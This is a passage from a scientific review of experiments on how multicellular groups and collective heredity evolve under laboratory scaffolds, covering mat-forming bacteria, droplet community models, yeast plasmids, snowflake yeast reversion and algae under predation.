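Rose and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a trade-off already present among the 15 ancestral mat formers. Types that built denser mats tended to switch less reliably (correlation −0.71). When seeds from different mats share a vial, the type that produces the most mat-forming cells there founds the next generation, so selection favors dense growth. Pooling also makes the groups alike. If one mat happens to produce smooth cells early, its descendants dominate the mixture and then all eight vials. The next mats are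 then nearly identical, which leaves little variation for lineage selection to act on. The researchers inferred this loss of variation from how alike the mats looked and did not measure it.

They also built a simulation in which each line had a growth rate and a probability of switching. With the trade-off, 600 runs of 20 cycles gave the same pattern as the experiment. Without it, switching improved in both treatments, though less when the seeds mixed. The simulated pattern therefore depended on the trade-off, but mixing weakened selection for switching even without it.

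Keeping the seeds apart was thus an essential part of the scaffold while the switch was evolving. Once a line has a good switch, it might no longer need this protection. Rose and colleagues conjecture that groups in a structured environment could evolve features, such as their own boundaries, that let them persist after the structure disappears. They did not test this, but an experimenter could do so by moving lines that evolved separately into the mixed regime and tracking their ability to switch.

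### Disabling the switch

In 2025 experiments separate from their 2024 model of coordinated cells, Doulcier and colleagues asked whether line 17's switch would remain useful over a longer period. They used one version of the line with its switch and one whose *mutS* gene the earlier team had restored. Each version went through ten more generations in the usual 17 mm wide vials and in 35 mm wide vials, which need a larger and stronger mat. Each combination of version and vial size had 48 lines in six blocks of eight, and surviving lines replaced dead ones as before.

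| Version of line 17 | Standard vials | Large vials |
|---|---|---|
| Switch intact | Few lines died, but performance declined after the third generation | Many mats failed at first, and few did from the fifth generation on |
| Switch disabled | Many lines died, with no clear sign of adaptation | Nearly all lines died, until a new mutation restored fast switching |

In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the large vials, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones. In large vials, lines without a switch survived only because of a mutation that arose in the second generation in *mutL*, another gene that helps to repair copying errors. Every such line alive at the end descended from the one vial where the mutation appeared. When the researchers reversed it, most of the gain disappeared, mainly because smooth cells were again slow to produce mat formers. If the researchers had not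 replaced dead lines, all 48 lines in this treatment would have died out by the third generation.

A switch evolved again through damage to DNA repair, which makes the 2014 result look less like a fluke. But the repeat was not wholly independent, because restoring *mutS* left line 17's other mutations in place. Those mutations may have made a new switch easier to evolve than it was for the original ancestor.

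The most direct evidence on whether the trait lasts comes from the lines with an intact switch in standard vials. They were kept under the regime in which the switch had evolved, and half of the founding lines were still represented at the end. Even so, their mats became less durable and their switching less reliable. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that the low death rate caused this decline. When few lines die, the researchers rarely replace one line with another, so selection acts mostly among cells inside each vial and erodes traits that help only the line. They expect performance to fall until enough lines die for selection between lines to balance selection within them.

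If they are right, deaths must keep occurring for the switch to keep working well. The damaged *mutS* gene offers another explanation. These lines fixed about 13 mutations per generation, against one in the lines with the restored gene, so harmful mutations might have accumulated. Lines with the switch fixed mutations about as fast in the large vials, yet all the descendants tested there did better than their ancestor, which counts against mutation as the whole explanation. But the comparison does not settle the matter, because those lines were poorly suited to large vials at first and had more room to improve.

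### A switch made of repeats

A damaged repair gene raises the mutation rate throughout the genome, causing many harmful mutations along with the useful ones. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, found a line that evolved a high mutation rate at a single place in the genome. They started four populations of eight lines, again required each line to alternate between mat formers and smooth cells, and replaced the lines that failed. Two populations evolved DNA repair defects that raised the overall mutation rate 300-fold or more. Another died out after 48 transitions between cell types. The last went through 80 transitions over 720 days of growth and produced the line with the high local mutation rate.

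The 548 mutations identified in this population were spread over 84 genes. At first, the lines changed form by many mutational routes, some of which left them unable to change back. Over time, changes concentrated in a gene called *pflu0185*, which accounted for 306 of the 520 transitions. Its protein breaks down cyclic-di-GMP, so cells with a working copy of the gene stay smooth and those with a broken copy form mats.

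The copying machinery sometimes duplicates a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. Because seven is not a multiple of three, one extra copy garbles the gene and turns the cell into a mat former. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, as does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters. Repeats also make further errors of this kind more likely. One extra copy raised the local error rate about 150-fold over the rate in the genotype from which the final lines descended, and five extra copies raised it to roughly 10,000 times the original rate. The rate elsewhere in the genome hardly changed.

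Many earlier mutations had prepared the way. Some had damaged the protein, and others had compensated by making the cell read the gene more often. By the end, the cell read the gene 30 times as actively as the ancestor did, and heavily read genes are more prone to copying errors. Each mutation spread because it produced the cell type required at that moment. Selection among lines then favored those whose earlier mutations had left them able to switch again.

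With the repeat in use, the share of lines that died at each transition fell from 26% to 10%. If the risk stayed constant and nobody replaced the dead lines, about 5 of 100 lines would survive ten transitions at the higher rate and about 35 at the lower one. After 40 transitions, only one or two would survive even at the lower rate. The switch made the lines less dependent on replacement, but they still needed it to persist over many transitions.

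Barnett and colleagues then changed the pace of the environment to one transition every 24 hours. They founded 32 lines from a mat former with one extra copy of the repeat and cut the population in each vial 30-fold. Most lines became smooth at the first transition by losing the extra copy, and all of these died at the next because they could not change back in time. The lines that had gained three copies survived and left descendants throughout the experiment. After ten transitions, the lines had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

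This shows that the switch can adapt quickly to a harsher regime. The original, slower regime hints at what happens under weaker demands. Every line that had gained extra copies there periodically went back to one, apparently because large populations with days to switch didn't need extreme mutation rates. The switch is easy to lose because of the same repeat that makes switching easy. Yet cells still transcribe the gene heavily after losing the extra copies, so they can probably regain them faster than the ancestor could have acquired them.

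Transitions that used the repeat during the six-day phase were also more likely to carry additional mutations (21%, against 6% for other transitions). Some of these mutations improved growth in the mat or among the smooth cells. Barnett and colleagues attribute this to early-switching cells having more time to adapt to their new conditions. This advantage might help maintain the repeat, but it too depends on conditions continuing to alternate.

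### What remains outside the cells

After evolution, the cells and the researchers supply different parts of the life cycle:

| Part of the cycle | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Frequent change between mat formers and smooth cells | The genome |
| Conditions that favor each cell type in turn | The cells, which use up oxygen and build the mat |
| Boundaries between groups | The glass vials |
| Length of each phase | The researchers' schedule |
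| Founding of each mat by a single genotype | The researchers, who pick one colony |
| Movement to fresh broth | The researchers |
| Replacement of dead lines | The researchers |

The genome now encodes the capacity to switch, which makes offspring mats resemble their parents more reliably. Reproduction still depends on the experimenter, because a line 17 mat cannot move its own seeds to fresh broth. By Bourrat's classification, the mats remain Darwinian-like, although one of the mechanisms they need is now inside the cells.

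None of the four experiments stopped the regime and followed the switch afterward. The 2014 and 2025 work on line 17 did the reverse, removing the evolved trait and keeping the scaffold, which shows what the switch contributes while the cycle is running. Rose and colleagues changed one part of the scaffold from the start, which shows what a switch needs in order to evolve. The declining lines in standard vials are the closest evidence about weaker selection, but even there the transfers and the replacement of dead lines continued.

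The switch would probably decay if the regime stopped. In the long experiment by Barnett and colleagues, lines kept dying mainly because some cells had become smooth by destroying the machinery that makes cellulose. Such cells do well at first but cannot form a mat again. The regime removes them by letting their lines die and replacing those lines with copies of better ones. Without it, only a renewed need for a mat would remove them. The speed of decay is unknown. A proper test would be to propagate line 17 with no requirement to alternate, return samples to the cycle at intervals, and compare them with lines that had stayed in it.

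The result might differ for cells that switch by regulating their genes, as animal cells do, because regulation does not require a new mutation at each step. Doulcier and colleagues think the older protocol leaves almost no room for such regulation to evolve, because it identifies seeds by how their colonies look. They report that, in unpublished work, a revised protocol that instead tests whether cells can disperse has produced lines with this regulation. A doctoral thesis from the same institute, Summers (2023), *Evolution of developmental regulation in a simple multicellular life cycle*, is also about gene regulation in this life cycle.

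## Can a mixed group evolve to produce offspring that resemble it?

In the patch model and the mat experiments, a single cell founds each new group, which is a large part of why offspring groups resemble their parents. A group that needs two kinds of members can start from a single cell only if one kind can turn into the other, as the mat-forming bacteria do by mutation. Otherwise it needs several founders, and they may be a poor sample of the parent group. Biologists call the joining of unlike members into one individual an egalitarian transition. The best-known case is the eukaryotic cell, the type that makes up animals and plants, which began as a partnership between free-living microbes.

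### Why the mix changes

Suppose half the cells in a group are red and half are blue, and each new group starts with four cells drawn at random. Only 38% of the new groups get two cells of each color, and one in eight gets a single color. If both kinds grow equally well, each group keeps the mix it started with and passes on another random sample. After three rounds of sampling, about half of the lines of descent contain only one color and cannot recover the other.

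More founders reduce the sampling error but do not eliminate it. With 15 founders, about 30% of the new groups still start with at least twice as many cells of one color as of the other. Unequal growth adds a further error that, unlike sampling error, always goes in the same direction. If red cells divide faster, every group shifts toward red in every generation.

Artificial selection can work on whole communities of microbes. In two studies from 2000, Swenson and colleagues got a response to selection by repeatedly propagating the soil communities that had the most extreme effects on plant growth or on the breakdown of a pollutant. They pooled the selected communities before starting new ones, which makes it harder to tell what the offspring inherited. Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) used a model in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level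 heredity* to ask how resemblance between parent and offspring communities could evolve.

### Selecting droplets for color

They imagined droplets of liquid suspended in oil, each containing red and blue microbes, and an experimenter who wants purple droplets with equal numbers of both. Their main simulation has 1,000 droplets. Each starts with 15 cells, which grow for a fixed time. The 200 droplets furthest from an equal mix then die. Every survivor leaves one offspring, and randomly chosen survivors leave extra offspring to replace the dead droplets. Cells never move between droplets or change color, but mutations can alter how fast they grow and how strongly they hold back cells of the other color. In the control, 200 randomly chosen droplets die instead.

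Purple droplets disappeared from the control in fewer than ten generations, leaving only red ones. Under selection for purple, the population also shifted toward red at first, because the original red cells grew faster. For a few tens of generations, selection maintained the mix only by discarding the worst droplets. In this process, known as stochastic correction, chance makes some offspring acceptable, and selection removes enough of the others to keep the population going. In a run without mutation, it preserved both colors, but the droplets still shifted toward red in every generation.

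When mutation was possible, the trend reversed at about generation 1,000. The droplets became more alike, and by generation 7,000 their average color had reached the target. Purple droplets now had purple offspring even when the founding sample was far from an equal mix.

### How the cells restore the mix

Doulcier and colleagues approximate growth inside a droplet with the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of competing populations. With R red cells and B blue cells, the equations are

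dR/dt = r₁R[1 − (a₁₁R + a₁₂B)/K]

dB/dt = r₂B[1 − (a₂₁R + a₂₂B)/K]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates in a nearly empty droplet, and K sets how many cells the droplet can hold. Each of the other terms measures how strongly cells of one color slow the growth of cells of the same or the other color. In the main simulation K was 1,500, r₁ started at 6 and r₂ at 4. The last column of this table gives the values that, according to the paper's analysis, restore an equal mix most effectively:

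| Term | What it measures | Starting value | Most effective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁ | Effect of red cells on red cells | 0.8 | 0.8 (cannot mutate) |
| a₁₂ | Effect of blue cells on red cells | 0.15 | 0 |
| a₂₁ | Effect of red cells on blue cells | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| a₂₂ | Effect of blue cells on blue cells | 0.3 | 0.3 (cannot mutate) |

In a nearly empty droplet, the bracketed parts of the equations are close to 1, so the mix depends almost entirely on the growth rates. As the droplet fills, the mix comes to depend mainly on the interaction terms. With the starting values, a droplet that grew until its numbers stopped changing would end up about 19% red. The droplets never reached that point because each generation ended while the red cells' faster growth still dominated.

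Evolution solved this in stages. First, the growth rates of the two colors became more similar, which reduced the bias toward red. Both rates then rose, so that droplets filled up before the generation ended and the interactions had time to take effect. Finally, the interactions changed until blue cells had almost no effect on red ones, while red cells inhibited blue ones.

This works because, at the most effective values, red cells grow until they reach 1,500/0.8 = 1,875, however many blue cells there are. Blue cells then have room for (1,500 − 0.5 × 1,875)/0.3, which is also 1,875. If red cells are scarce at the start, blue cells may get ahead for a while, but they decline again as the red population grows to its limit. In the model, the color whose final number doesn't depend on the other's is always the one that would have the smaller population if it lived alone, regardless of which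 grows faster.

The equations can also be used to compare three kinds of cells. The first set of results below assumes unlimited growth for one generation at the starting rates of 6 and 4. The last set assumes that cells with the most effective interactions grow until their numbers stop changing.

| Red cells among the 15 founders | Final share of red if red grows faster | Final share of red if both grow equally, without interactions | Final share of red with evolved interactions |
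|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | 87% | 47% | 50% |
| 12 | 97% | 80% | 50% |

When Doulcier and colleagues removed all competition from the model, equal growth evolved. Equal growth ends the systematic shift toward red, but a droplet that starts with a poor mix of founders keeps that mix and passes it on, so the population still depends on selection to discard the failures. Only competitive interactions correct errors within a droplet's lifetime. Doulcier and colleagues call this developmental correction because the offspring, like an embryo, grows into the parent's form from a variety of starting points.

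The result held in 60 further simulations across three settings. No population lost a color entirely, and the average droplet always finished within a few percent of the target. Selection could also produce mixes other than half and half, although extreme targets took longer and gave more variable results.

If the growth period is too short or there are too few founders, however, the droplets never become crowded enough for interactions to matter, and the faster color takes over. An experimenter can compensate for a shorter growth period by adding founders. Interactions also cannot restore a color that is missing from a droplet's founders. With 15 founders from an equal mix, about one droplet in 16,000 lacks a color, but with four founders, one in eight would. The whole population might also lose a color before correction evolves, a risk the researchers did not quantify.

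### Stopping selection for purple

Doulcier and colleagues also tested what happens when selection for color stops. They let droplets die at random in each generation, both for the evolved cells and for cells that had the ancestral traits but started from the same distribution of colors. Without mutation, the ancestral droplets all became a single color in fewer than ten generations, while most of the evolved droplets stayed close to purple. With mutation, the evolved droplets went on producing purple offspring for more than 200 generations before random changes in the cells' traits eroded the correction.

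This is a proper removal test with a suitable control, and the population slowly reverted. It had no second stable state to keep it from reverting. The mechanism that the cells evolved over 10,000 generations of selection lasted a couple of hundred generations after selection stopped.

That number means little for real microbes. To save computing time, the simulation adds a new mutant whenever one variant dies out in a droplet, so the supply of mutations is artificial. In the model, a red cell that holds back blue cells also does no worse against other red cells than one that doesn't, so only drift erodes the correction. If red cells had to make a toxin that slowed their own growth to have this effect, cells that stopped making it would spread inside every droplet, and the purple color might disappear much sooner.

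The test also removed only the selection for color. Oil still separated the droplets, and the imagined experimenter still diluted them and supplied fresh food on schedule. In Bourrat's terms, the droplets remain Darwinian-like, although their cells now produce the resemblance between parent and offspring. Doulcier and colleagues describe this change as an initial step toward endogenization. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology presents the model as groundwork for planned experiments with a device that can select droplets automatically.

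### Yeast with two plasmids

The preprint *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) reports a yeast experiment that produced resemblance in a different way. The collective is a single yeast cell, and the particles are plasmids, small DNA molecules that copy themselves separately from the chromosomes. The researchers engineered yeast to carry two plasmids, one encoding a red fluorescent protein and the other a green one. Cells that make both proteins look yellow, and the researchers selected for yellow cells.

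A cell with several copies of each of two plasmids faces the same problem as a droplet. When the cell divides, each daughter gets a sample of the copies, and one plasmid may also replicate faster than the other. *Intracellular competition shapes plasmid population dynamics*, a study of bacteria, describes a possible trade-off between how quickly a plasmid replicates and how well its host cell does.

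Without selection at the level of the cell, the control lines quickly lost their yellow color. Selection preserved the color, but at first yellow cells rarely produced yellow offspring. This matches the early stage of the droplet model, in which selection maintains a trait that parents do not reliably pass on. Over 70 cycles of selection, yellow cells came to produce yellow offspring reliably.

The plasmids had recombined with each other and with the 2µ plasmid, which yeast carries naturally, to form a single molecule that copied itself as a unit. Every copy of this chimera contained both the red and the green parts, so a daughter cell that received any copy received both, and neither color could outgrow the other. The cells had not evolved a way to balance two separate plasmids.

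The chimeras were stable only with mutations that inactivated Flp1, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA at particular sites. *The impact of evolutionary dynamics and expression plasmid stability*, a study of yeast used to manufacture proteins, showed that such an enzyme cut out a resistance gene lying between two working target sites but left it in place when the sites were damaged. A chimera made from several plasmids probably contains more than one of these sites, so a working Flp1 could break it up again. This likely explains why the mutations were necessary, but it has not been demonstrated.

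Similar joining has occurred in an RNA experiment. In *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) describe how separately copied RNA molecules became linked as they evolved. Linkage ensures that offspring inherit both genes, but the longer molecules take longer to copy.

The yeast preprint presents heredity as a product of selection rather than a precondition for it. This seems right for the yellow color, but in both the yeast and the droplet model, the members of the groups already had heredity. Plasmids copied their own sequences, and the microbes in the droplet model passed on their growth rates and interactions. Selection on groups could therefore favor lineages whose members happened to make better groups, even though the groups themselves were poor at producing offspring that resembled them.

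In the yeast control, unevolved cells lose the yellow color without selection. The preprint's abstract does not mention a test like the droplet one, in which selection stops after resemblance has evolved. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reliable inheritance can evolve under a scaffold, but weaker evidence on how long it lasts once the scaffold is removed.

### Regulation and fusion

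Regulation and fusion would probably fail in different ways once selection stopped. Developmental correction depends on several quantities having roughly the right values, and each mutation can change any of them slightly. The red and blue cells also remain separate replicators, so as the correction weakens, sampling and unequal growth begin to shift the color ratio again, and a droplet that loses one color cannot regain it. Regulation's advantage over fusion is that it can hold members at many different ratios without joining them.

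Fusion removes the sampling problem, since even four founding copies drawn at random would all carry both colors. Because Flp1 is inactive, one likely way for the plasmids to separate again is also blocked. This alone would not make the change a ratchet, which requires that separation harm the parts that leave.

Cells could still lose their yellow color once nobody selects for it. A chimera with a broken red gene would then do no worse than an intact one, and a chimera that has lost the gene entirely might copy itself faster because it is shorter. A cell carrying either plasmid would turn green, but the fusion of the two original plasmids, which selection for color produced, would remain. An experimenter who stopped selecting for yellow would therefore need to track both the color of the cells and the structure of their plasmids.

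## Do laboratory-evolved multicellular organisms stay multicellular when selection stops?

Single-celled yeast can evolve into clusters of many cells within weeks if an experimenter keeps only the cells that sink fastest. After researchers stopped this selection, single cells dominated most populations on agar plates within 17 days. In well-mixed liquid, the populations still consisted mostly of clusters after 30 days, although the clusters had become smaller.

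### Settling selection

Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells. In settling selection, the experimenter grows a culture in liquid for 24 hours, lets it stand for a few minutes and transfers only what has sunk to the bottom into fresh food. Clusters sink faster than lone cells, so they are more likely to be transferred. This is a quick way to select for large size, which may help cells in nature for other reasons, such as protection from predators. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that the method does not imitate any particular natural environment.

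Ratcliff and colleagues introduced the method in 2012. They started ten populations from one clone, and all ten evolved multicellularity within 60 days (Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano, 2018, *The Cost of Being Big*). *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports the same result in a dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, whose lineage separated from that of brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. The researchers let each culture stand for seven minutes and passed on the bottom 6.7%. All ten populations contained clusters by the tenth round, after about 70 generations.

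*Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* describes another experiment, which included populations that were never selected for settling. Brewer's yeast formed no clusters in 19 days without settling selection, and with it formed clusters only on day 19. The dairy yeast formed clusters in all six populations within a week of settling selection, and occasionally produced multicellular colonies without it. Brewer's yeast, at least, is clearly single-celled without this selection.

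### How a snowflake cluster grows and breaks

A yeast cell reproduces by growing a bud that becomes a daughter cell and separates. In the evolved clusters the daughter stays attached, and so do its own daughters, producing the branching shape that gave snowflake yeast its name. The usual cause is the loss of *ACE2*, a gene whose protein controls the activity of other genes. Brewer's yeast normally carries two copies of each gene, and one working copy of *ACE2* is enough to separate the cells, so both copies have to fail. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast* traces the branching form to *ACE2* or *AIM44* in the dairy yeast, and to six genes, including these two, in brewer's yeast.

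*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that as a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a link snaps and a branch breaks off. Cells that die inside the cluster also weaken the links. The branch becomes a new cluster, and because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, all its cells descend from the one at its base. A mutant cell therefore soon has descendants in clusters made up only of mutants. Cheats cannot spread from cluster to cluster, and each cluster is nearly clonal even though the cells have evolved no way of policing one another.

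Snowflake yeast therefore doesn't need reeds, patches or vials to form groups that reproduce. The way its cells divide separates the clusters, produces their offspring and makes the offspring resemble their parents. These properties are Darwinian, or close to it, by Bourrat's classification, and they arose with the loss of a single gene. The settling step gives clusters an advantage over single cells. Even though the mechanism for forming groups is internal, it can disappear if that advantage does.

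### Clonal clusters and sticky ones

Yeast can also form groups by aggregation, in which separate cells stick together. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues compared aggregating yeast with snowflake yeast. They made snowflake yeast by deleting *ACE2* from a single-celled strain, and aggregating yeast from the same strain by putting *FLO1*, a gene that makes cells stick to one another, under a switch that galactose turns on. They then kept 20 populations of each type on galactose for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations, with growth and settling every day. Afterward, they competed one evolved isolate from each population against its ancestor and measured its advantage separately for growth and settling.

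| Result after 24 weeks | Snowflake yeast | Aggregating yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Settling speed relative to ancestor | 1.3 times | 12 times |
| Fitness advantage during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Fitness advantage during settling | 28% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Populations with a detectable advantage during settling | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A caption gives the growth advantage of the aggregating yeast as 30%, which does not change the pattern.

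The aggregating yeast evolved to sink much better but gained almost no competitive advantage, because sticky cells pick up whatever cells are nearby, including those of the ancestor, which then sink with them. Pentz and colleagues measured how far cells of one type grouped with their own kind, on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation). Five evolved aggregating strains averaged 0.06, while snowflake clusters score 1. Selection for sinking could therefore favor genes that built better clusters in snowflake yeast, but in the aggregating yeast it acted mostly on growth rate.

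Clonal growth also has the disadvantage that chance plays a larger part in which mutations survive. A useful mutation in aggregating yeast can end up in many groups, whereas in snowflake yeast it starts in only a few, and all of them may fail to reach the bottom in time.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* tested which groups of yeast adapt as groups, and the settling step continued throughout the experiment. In comments published with the paper, one reviewer considered reversing the selection to be the key missing experiment. That test would have been informative because the evolved snowflake yeast owed most of their advantage to settling, while the evolved aggregating yeast owed most of theirs to growth, which would still be useful without the settling step.

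### A thousand days of selection

The longest snowflake experiment began with 15 populations. Five grew without oxygen, five had to use it and five could grow either way. The researchers selected for increasingly fast settling, and after 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, all five populations grown without oxygen had clusters visible to the naked eye. Pentz and colleagues put the increase in cluster size at up to 20,000-fold. Oxygen limited cluster size in the populations that relied on it, because it must diffuse into a cluster and runs short in the middle.

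Ten of the populations also doubled their genomes from two sets of chromosomes to four within the first 50 days, and kept all four sets for the next 950 days, or nearly 5,000 generations. This is surprising because yeast with four sets usually returns to two in laboratory evolution. The researchers recreated the doubling in other strains, modeled its physical effects and selected in the opposite direction. They concluded that extra chromosomes make cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger, and that this advantage kept the genome doubled.

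The settling step was still operating every day, and according to the researchers, it prevented the return to two sets of chromosomes. The doubled genome's persistence for 950 days is therefore not evidence that it had become independent of this support.

### Taking away the settling step

Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano grew multicellular strains from the 2012 experiment without the settling step, in two environments that did not favor sinking. On agar, they started three lines from each of ten strains, and every day they washed the cells off, diluted them and spread them on a new plate. In liquid, they started three lines from each of five strains and moved a small sample to fresh food every day. They followed both sets for 30 transfers, a little over 200 generations, and analyzed the five strains that had gone into both environments.

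| Measure | On agar | In well-mixed liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness cost of clusters against the single-celled ancestor | About 20% | About 10% |
| Early result | Single cells in the majority in most lines after 4 days | Very little change in the first 14 days |
| After 30 days | Mostly single cells, with some very small clusters | Mostly small clusters, with few single cells |

The early result on agar is a little less dramatic than it looks because it is based on counts of particles, not cells. A sample with equal numbers of single cells and 100-cell clusters still has 99% of its cells in clusters. Some of the single cells could also have been young clusters, because 10% to 30% of the particles at the start had one to three cells and would normally have grown larger. The evidence from day 17 is stronger, because the researchers isolated single cells and found that they remained single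 as they multiplied.

Clusters are at a disadvantage in the two environments for different reasons. In liquid, food reaches cells at the surface of a cluster more easily than those inside, and cells in the middle may have no room to divide. As an illustration, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano assume that only cells within 7.5 micrometers of the surface grow. A cluster 15 micrometers across would then grow as fast as loose cells, while about a third of the volume of a cluster 50 micrometers across would not be growing.

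Clusters did worse than single cells on agar because their cells landed in fewer places. Slow growth cannot explain the difference, since both grew at nearly the same rate. In the researchers' simulation of a plate, 25,000 single cells can scatter over thousands of places, but the same number of cells in clusters of 146 lands in only about 170. The cells in a cluster compete with one another for the food under them, leaving most of the plate to the single cells. The disadvantage shrank when the simulated colonies spread outward sooner.

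Growing the yeast on agar therefore removes settling selection but also adds a strong penalty for clustering, which the yeast had not faced under the settling regime. The lines grown in liquid are a cleaner test of what happens when selection stops. Their clusters shrank steadily but had not become single cells when the experiment ended.

### Low cost or a blocked return?

The clusters that remained in liquid could have lasted either because being a small cluster reduced fitness too little for selection to remove it quickly, or because something stopped the cells from becoming single again.

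The evidence favors the view that being multicellular is only a small disadvantage. A test for inertia requires introducing variants without the trait, and the competition tests came close to doing this. When Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano mixed five multicellular strains with their single-celled ancestor, the ancestor did better than all five in both environments. The ancestor is an imperfect stand-in for a cell that a cluster might produce, because it lacked the other mutations that the clusters had picked up. On agar, however, single cells descended from the clusters took over, so mutations back to single cells arise readily and the cells carrying them can live alone.

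In liquid, a slightly smaller cluster does slightly better, so these results show no fitness valley like the one in the model of coordinated cells. Once a cluster is so small that all its cells can grow, there is little left to gain from separating, and the last step back to single cells may take a very long time. Even on agar, clusters with an area below 405 square micrometers persisted for more than 30 days. Using an advantage estimated from the simulations, the researchers calculated that single cells starting as half of such a population would need about 240 generations, or 35 daily transfers, to replace the small clusters, which is longer than the experiment lasted.

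So these lines kept a reduced version of the trait because losing the rest would have made little difference. If conditions changed so that small clusters were at a disadvantage, the lines would probably become fully single-celled. If something blocked the return to single-celled life, single cells would not spread even where they had the opportunity.

The tested strains had spent no more than 60 days under settling selection, so they had little time to accumulate mutations that help a cluster but harm a cell living alone. Conlin (2018) models such mutations as ratchets in *Microbial evolution in changing environments*. The populations with a thousand days of selection would be a harder test, especially on agar, and the result could well be different.

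Yeast that clumps naturally can also return to single cells quickly. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, Kuzdzal‐Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019) reversed the usual method by letting cultures of a clumping strain stand for 45 minutes and taking the next day's founders from the top of the tube, where the single cells and small clumps remained. After 28 daily rounds, three lines had evolved single cells, and isolates from all three had mutations in *AMN1*, a gene that affects whether daughter cells separate. One isolate was a mixture of two clones with different mutations in that gene, so single cells had evolved at least four times in the three lines.

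This experiment selected directly against clumps, so it does not show what happens when support merely stops. It does show why clumps might survive without an experimenter selecting for them. The clumping ancestors grew faster than the single cells, relative to untreated controls, after exposure to freezing and thawing, hydrogen peroxide or ethanol, although they grew more slowly without stress. Clumping could therefore be a net advantage where stress is frequent. This benefit is unlikely to appear in a laboratory culture with plenty of food and a steady temperature, so a removal test there may underestimate how long clusters would last elsewhere.

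### What reverted yeast retains

The agar lines described above were part of a larger study of reversal. *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolution reversals to unicellularity* reports that all the replicate lines returned rapidly to single cells under strong selection against clusters. Adding some selection in favor of clusters barely slowed them. The strains still differed in how fast and in what way they reverted, partly because of their earlier evolution and partly because of chance.

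Some of the reverted yeast still carried the genetic change that had made them form clusters. When researchers made reverted strains mate with themselves, which reshuffles the two copies of each gene, some strains produced multicellular descendants. This would happen if a strain had repaired only one of its two broken copies of *ACE2*, because some of its offspring would inherit two broken copies. It would also happen if a mutation elsewhere in the genome masked the effect of the broken gene.

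Khey (2022), in *Genotypic and Phenotypic Evolution in Experimental Microbial Populations*, put reverted strains through settling selection again. They generally became multicellular faster than the original ancestor had. The time this took was similar among replicate populations of the same strain but differed between strains, which suggests that it depended on each strain's history. Several genes contributed to multicellularity this time, whereas a single gene had accounted for it the first time. One reverted strain had acquired the ability to change its form with its surroundings, though this had a drawback, and further selection hardly improved the ability.

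*Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2025) concludes that a lineage's earliest adaptations have lasting effects, even when its history covers only hundreds of generations. An experimenter who counts only clusters after the scaffold is removed can therefore miss part of what the scaffold did. The yeast on agar lost the trait, so it had not become internal, but they responded faster in a second period under the scaffold than in the first. An experimenter can detect this only by restoring the support and comparing the reverted lines with an ancestor that never had the support.

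### Algae and their predators

Predators can select for size without a settling step, since a cluster may be too large to swallow. In one experiment with the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, researchers started 24 populations with the same mixture of ten strains. They exposed 12 to the single-celled predator *Paramecium tetraurelia* and used a slow centrifuge to select the other 12 for settling. After 40 weekly transfers, or about 600 generations, 4 of the 12 populations with the predator had evolved multicellular structures, while none of the settling populations had.

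All the multicellular isolates descended from only two of the ten founding strains. A scaffold can therefore work in one lineage and have no visible effect in another under the same conditions. Settling produced clusters in all ten of the first yeast populations but in none of these algae.

The multicellular structures were heritable, so they were not just a temporary response to the predator. But heritable forms can still be lost: snowflake yeast also passes on its form reliably, and it lost that form on agar because single-celled mutants did better there.

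Whether algae stay in colonies after their predator is gone probably depends on how far the colonies have evolved. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes an experiment in which the ecologist Lutz Becks and his team exposed algae to rotifers, tiny animals that eat them. They were testing a theory that colonies first evolve better survival, then faster reproduction, and then specialized body and germ cells. If the predator disappeared after the first step, the colonies would no longer benefit from surviving attack but would still have any disadvantages of living in a group. Colonies that had also evolved to reproduce as fast as single cells would be at less of a disadvantage.

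Growing a multicellular isolate alone without predators would be a weak test, since the colonies could persist even if being multicellular no longer helped them. A better experiment would mix the colonies with single cells of the same ancestry and track both types for hundreds of generations, in some flasks with the predator and in others without it.

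## What makes collective organization hard to lose?

The yeast clusters on agar break up into free-living cells when conditions change, but plants and animals do not. Their ancestors became multicellular hundreds of millions of years ago, and evolutionary biologists have proposed several processes that could make group life harder to abandon the longer it lasts. Most of these processes leave a member that goes off alone worse off than its solitary ancestors were, so how well they preserve group life depends on what a lone member would face once the scaffold is gone.

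### Mutations that help in a group and harm alone

A ratchet is a change that benefits cells inside a group and harms them outside it. In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Libby and Ratcliff proposed that cells pick up such traits as their clusters adapt, which commits them to group life. Programmed cell death in snowflake yeast may be an example. Clusters repeatedly evolved higher rates of it, possibly because dying cells keep clusters small enough for food to reach the inside. A yeast cell living alone presumably gains nothing from a higher chance of dying.

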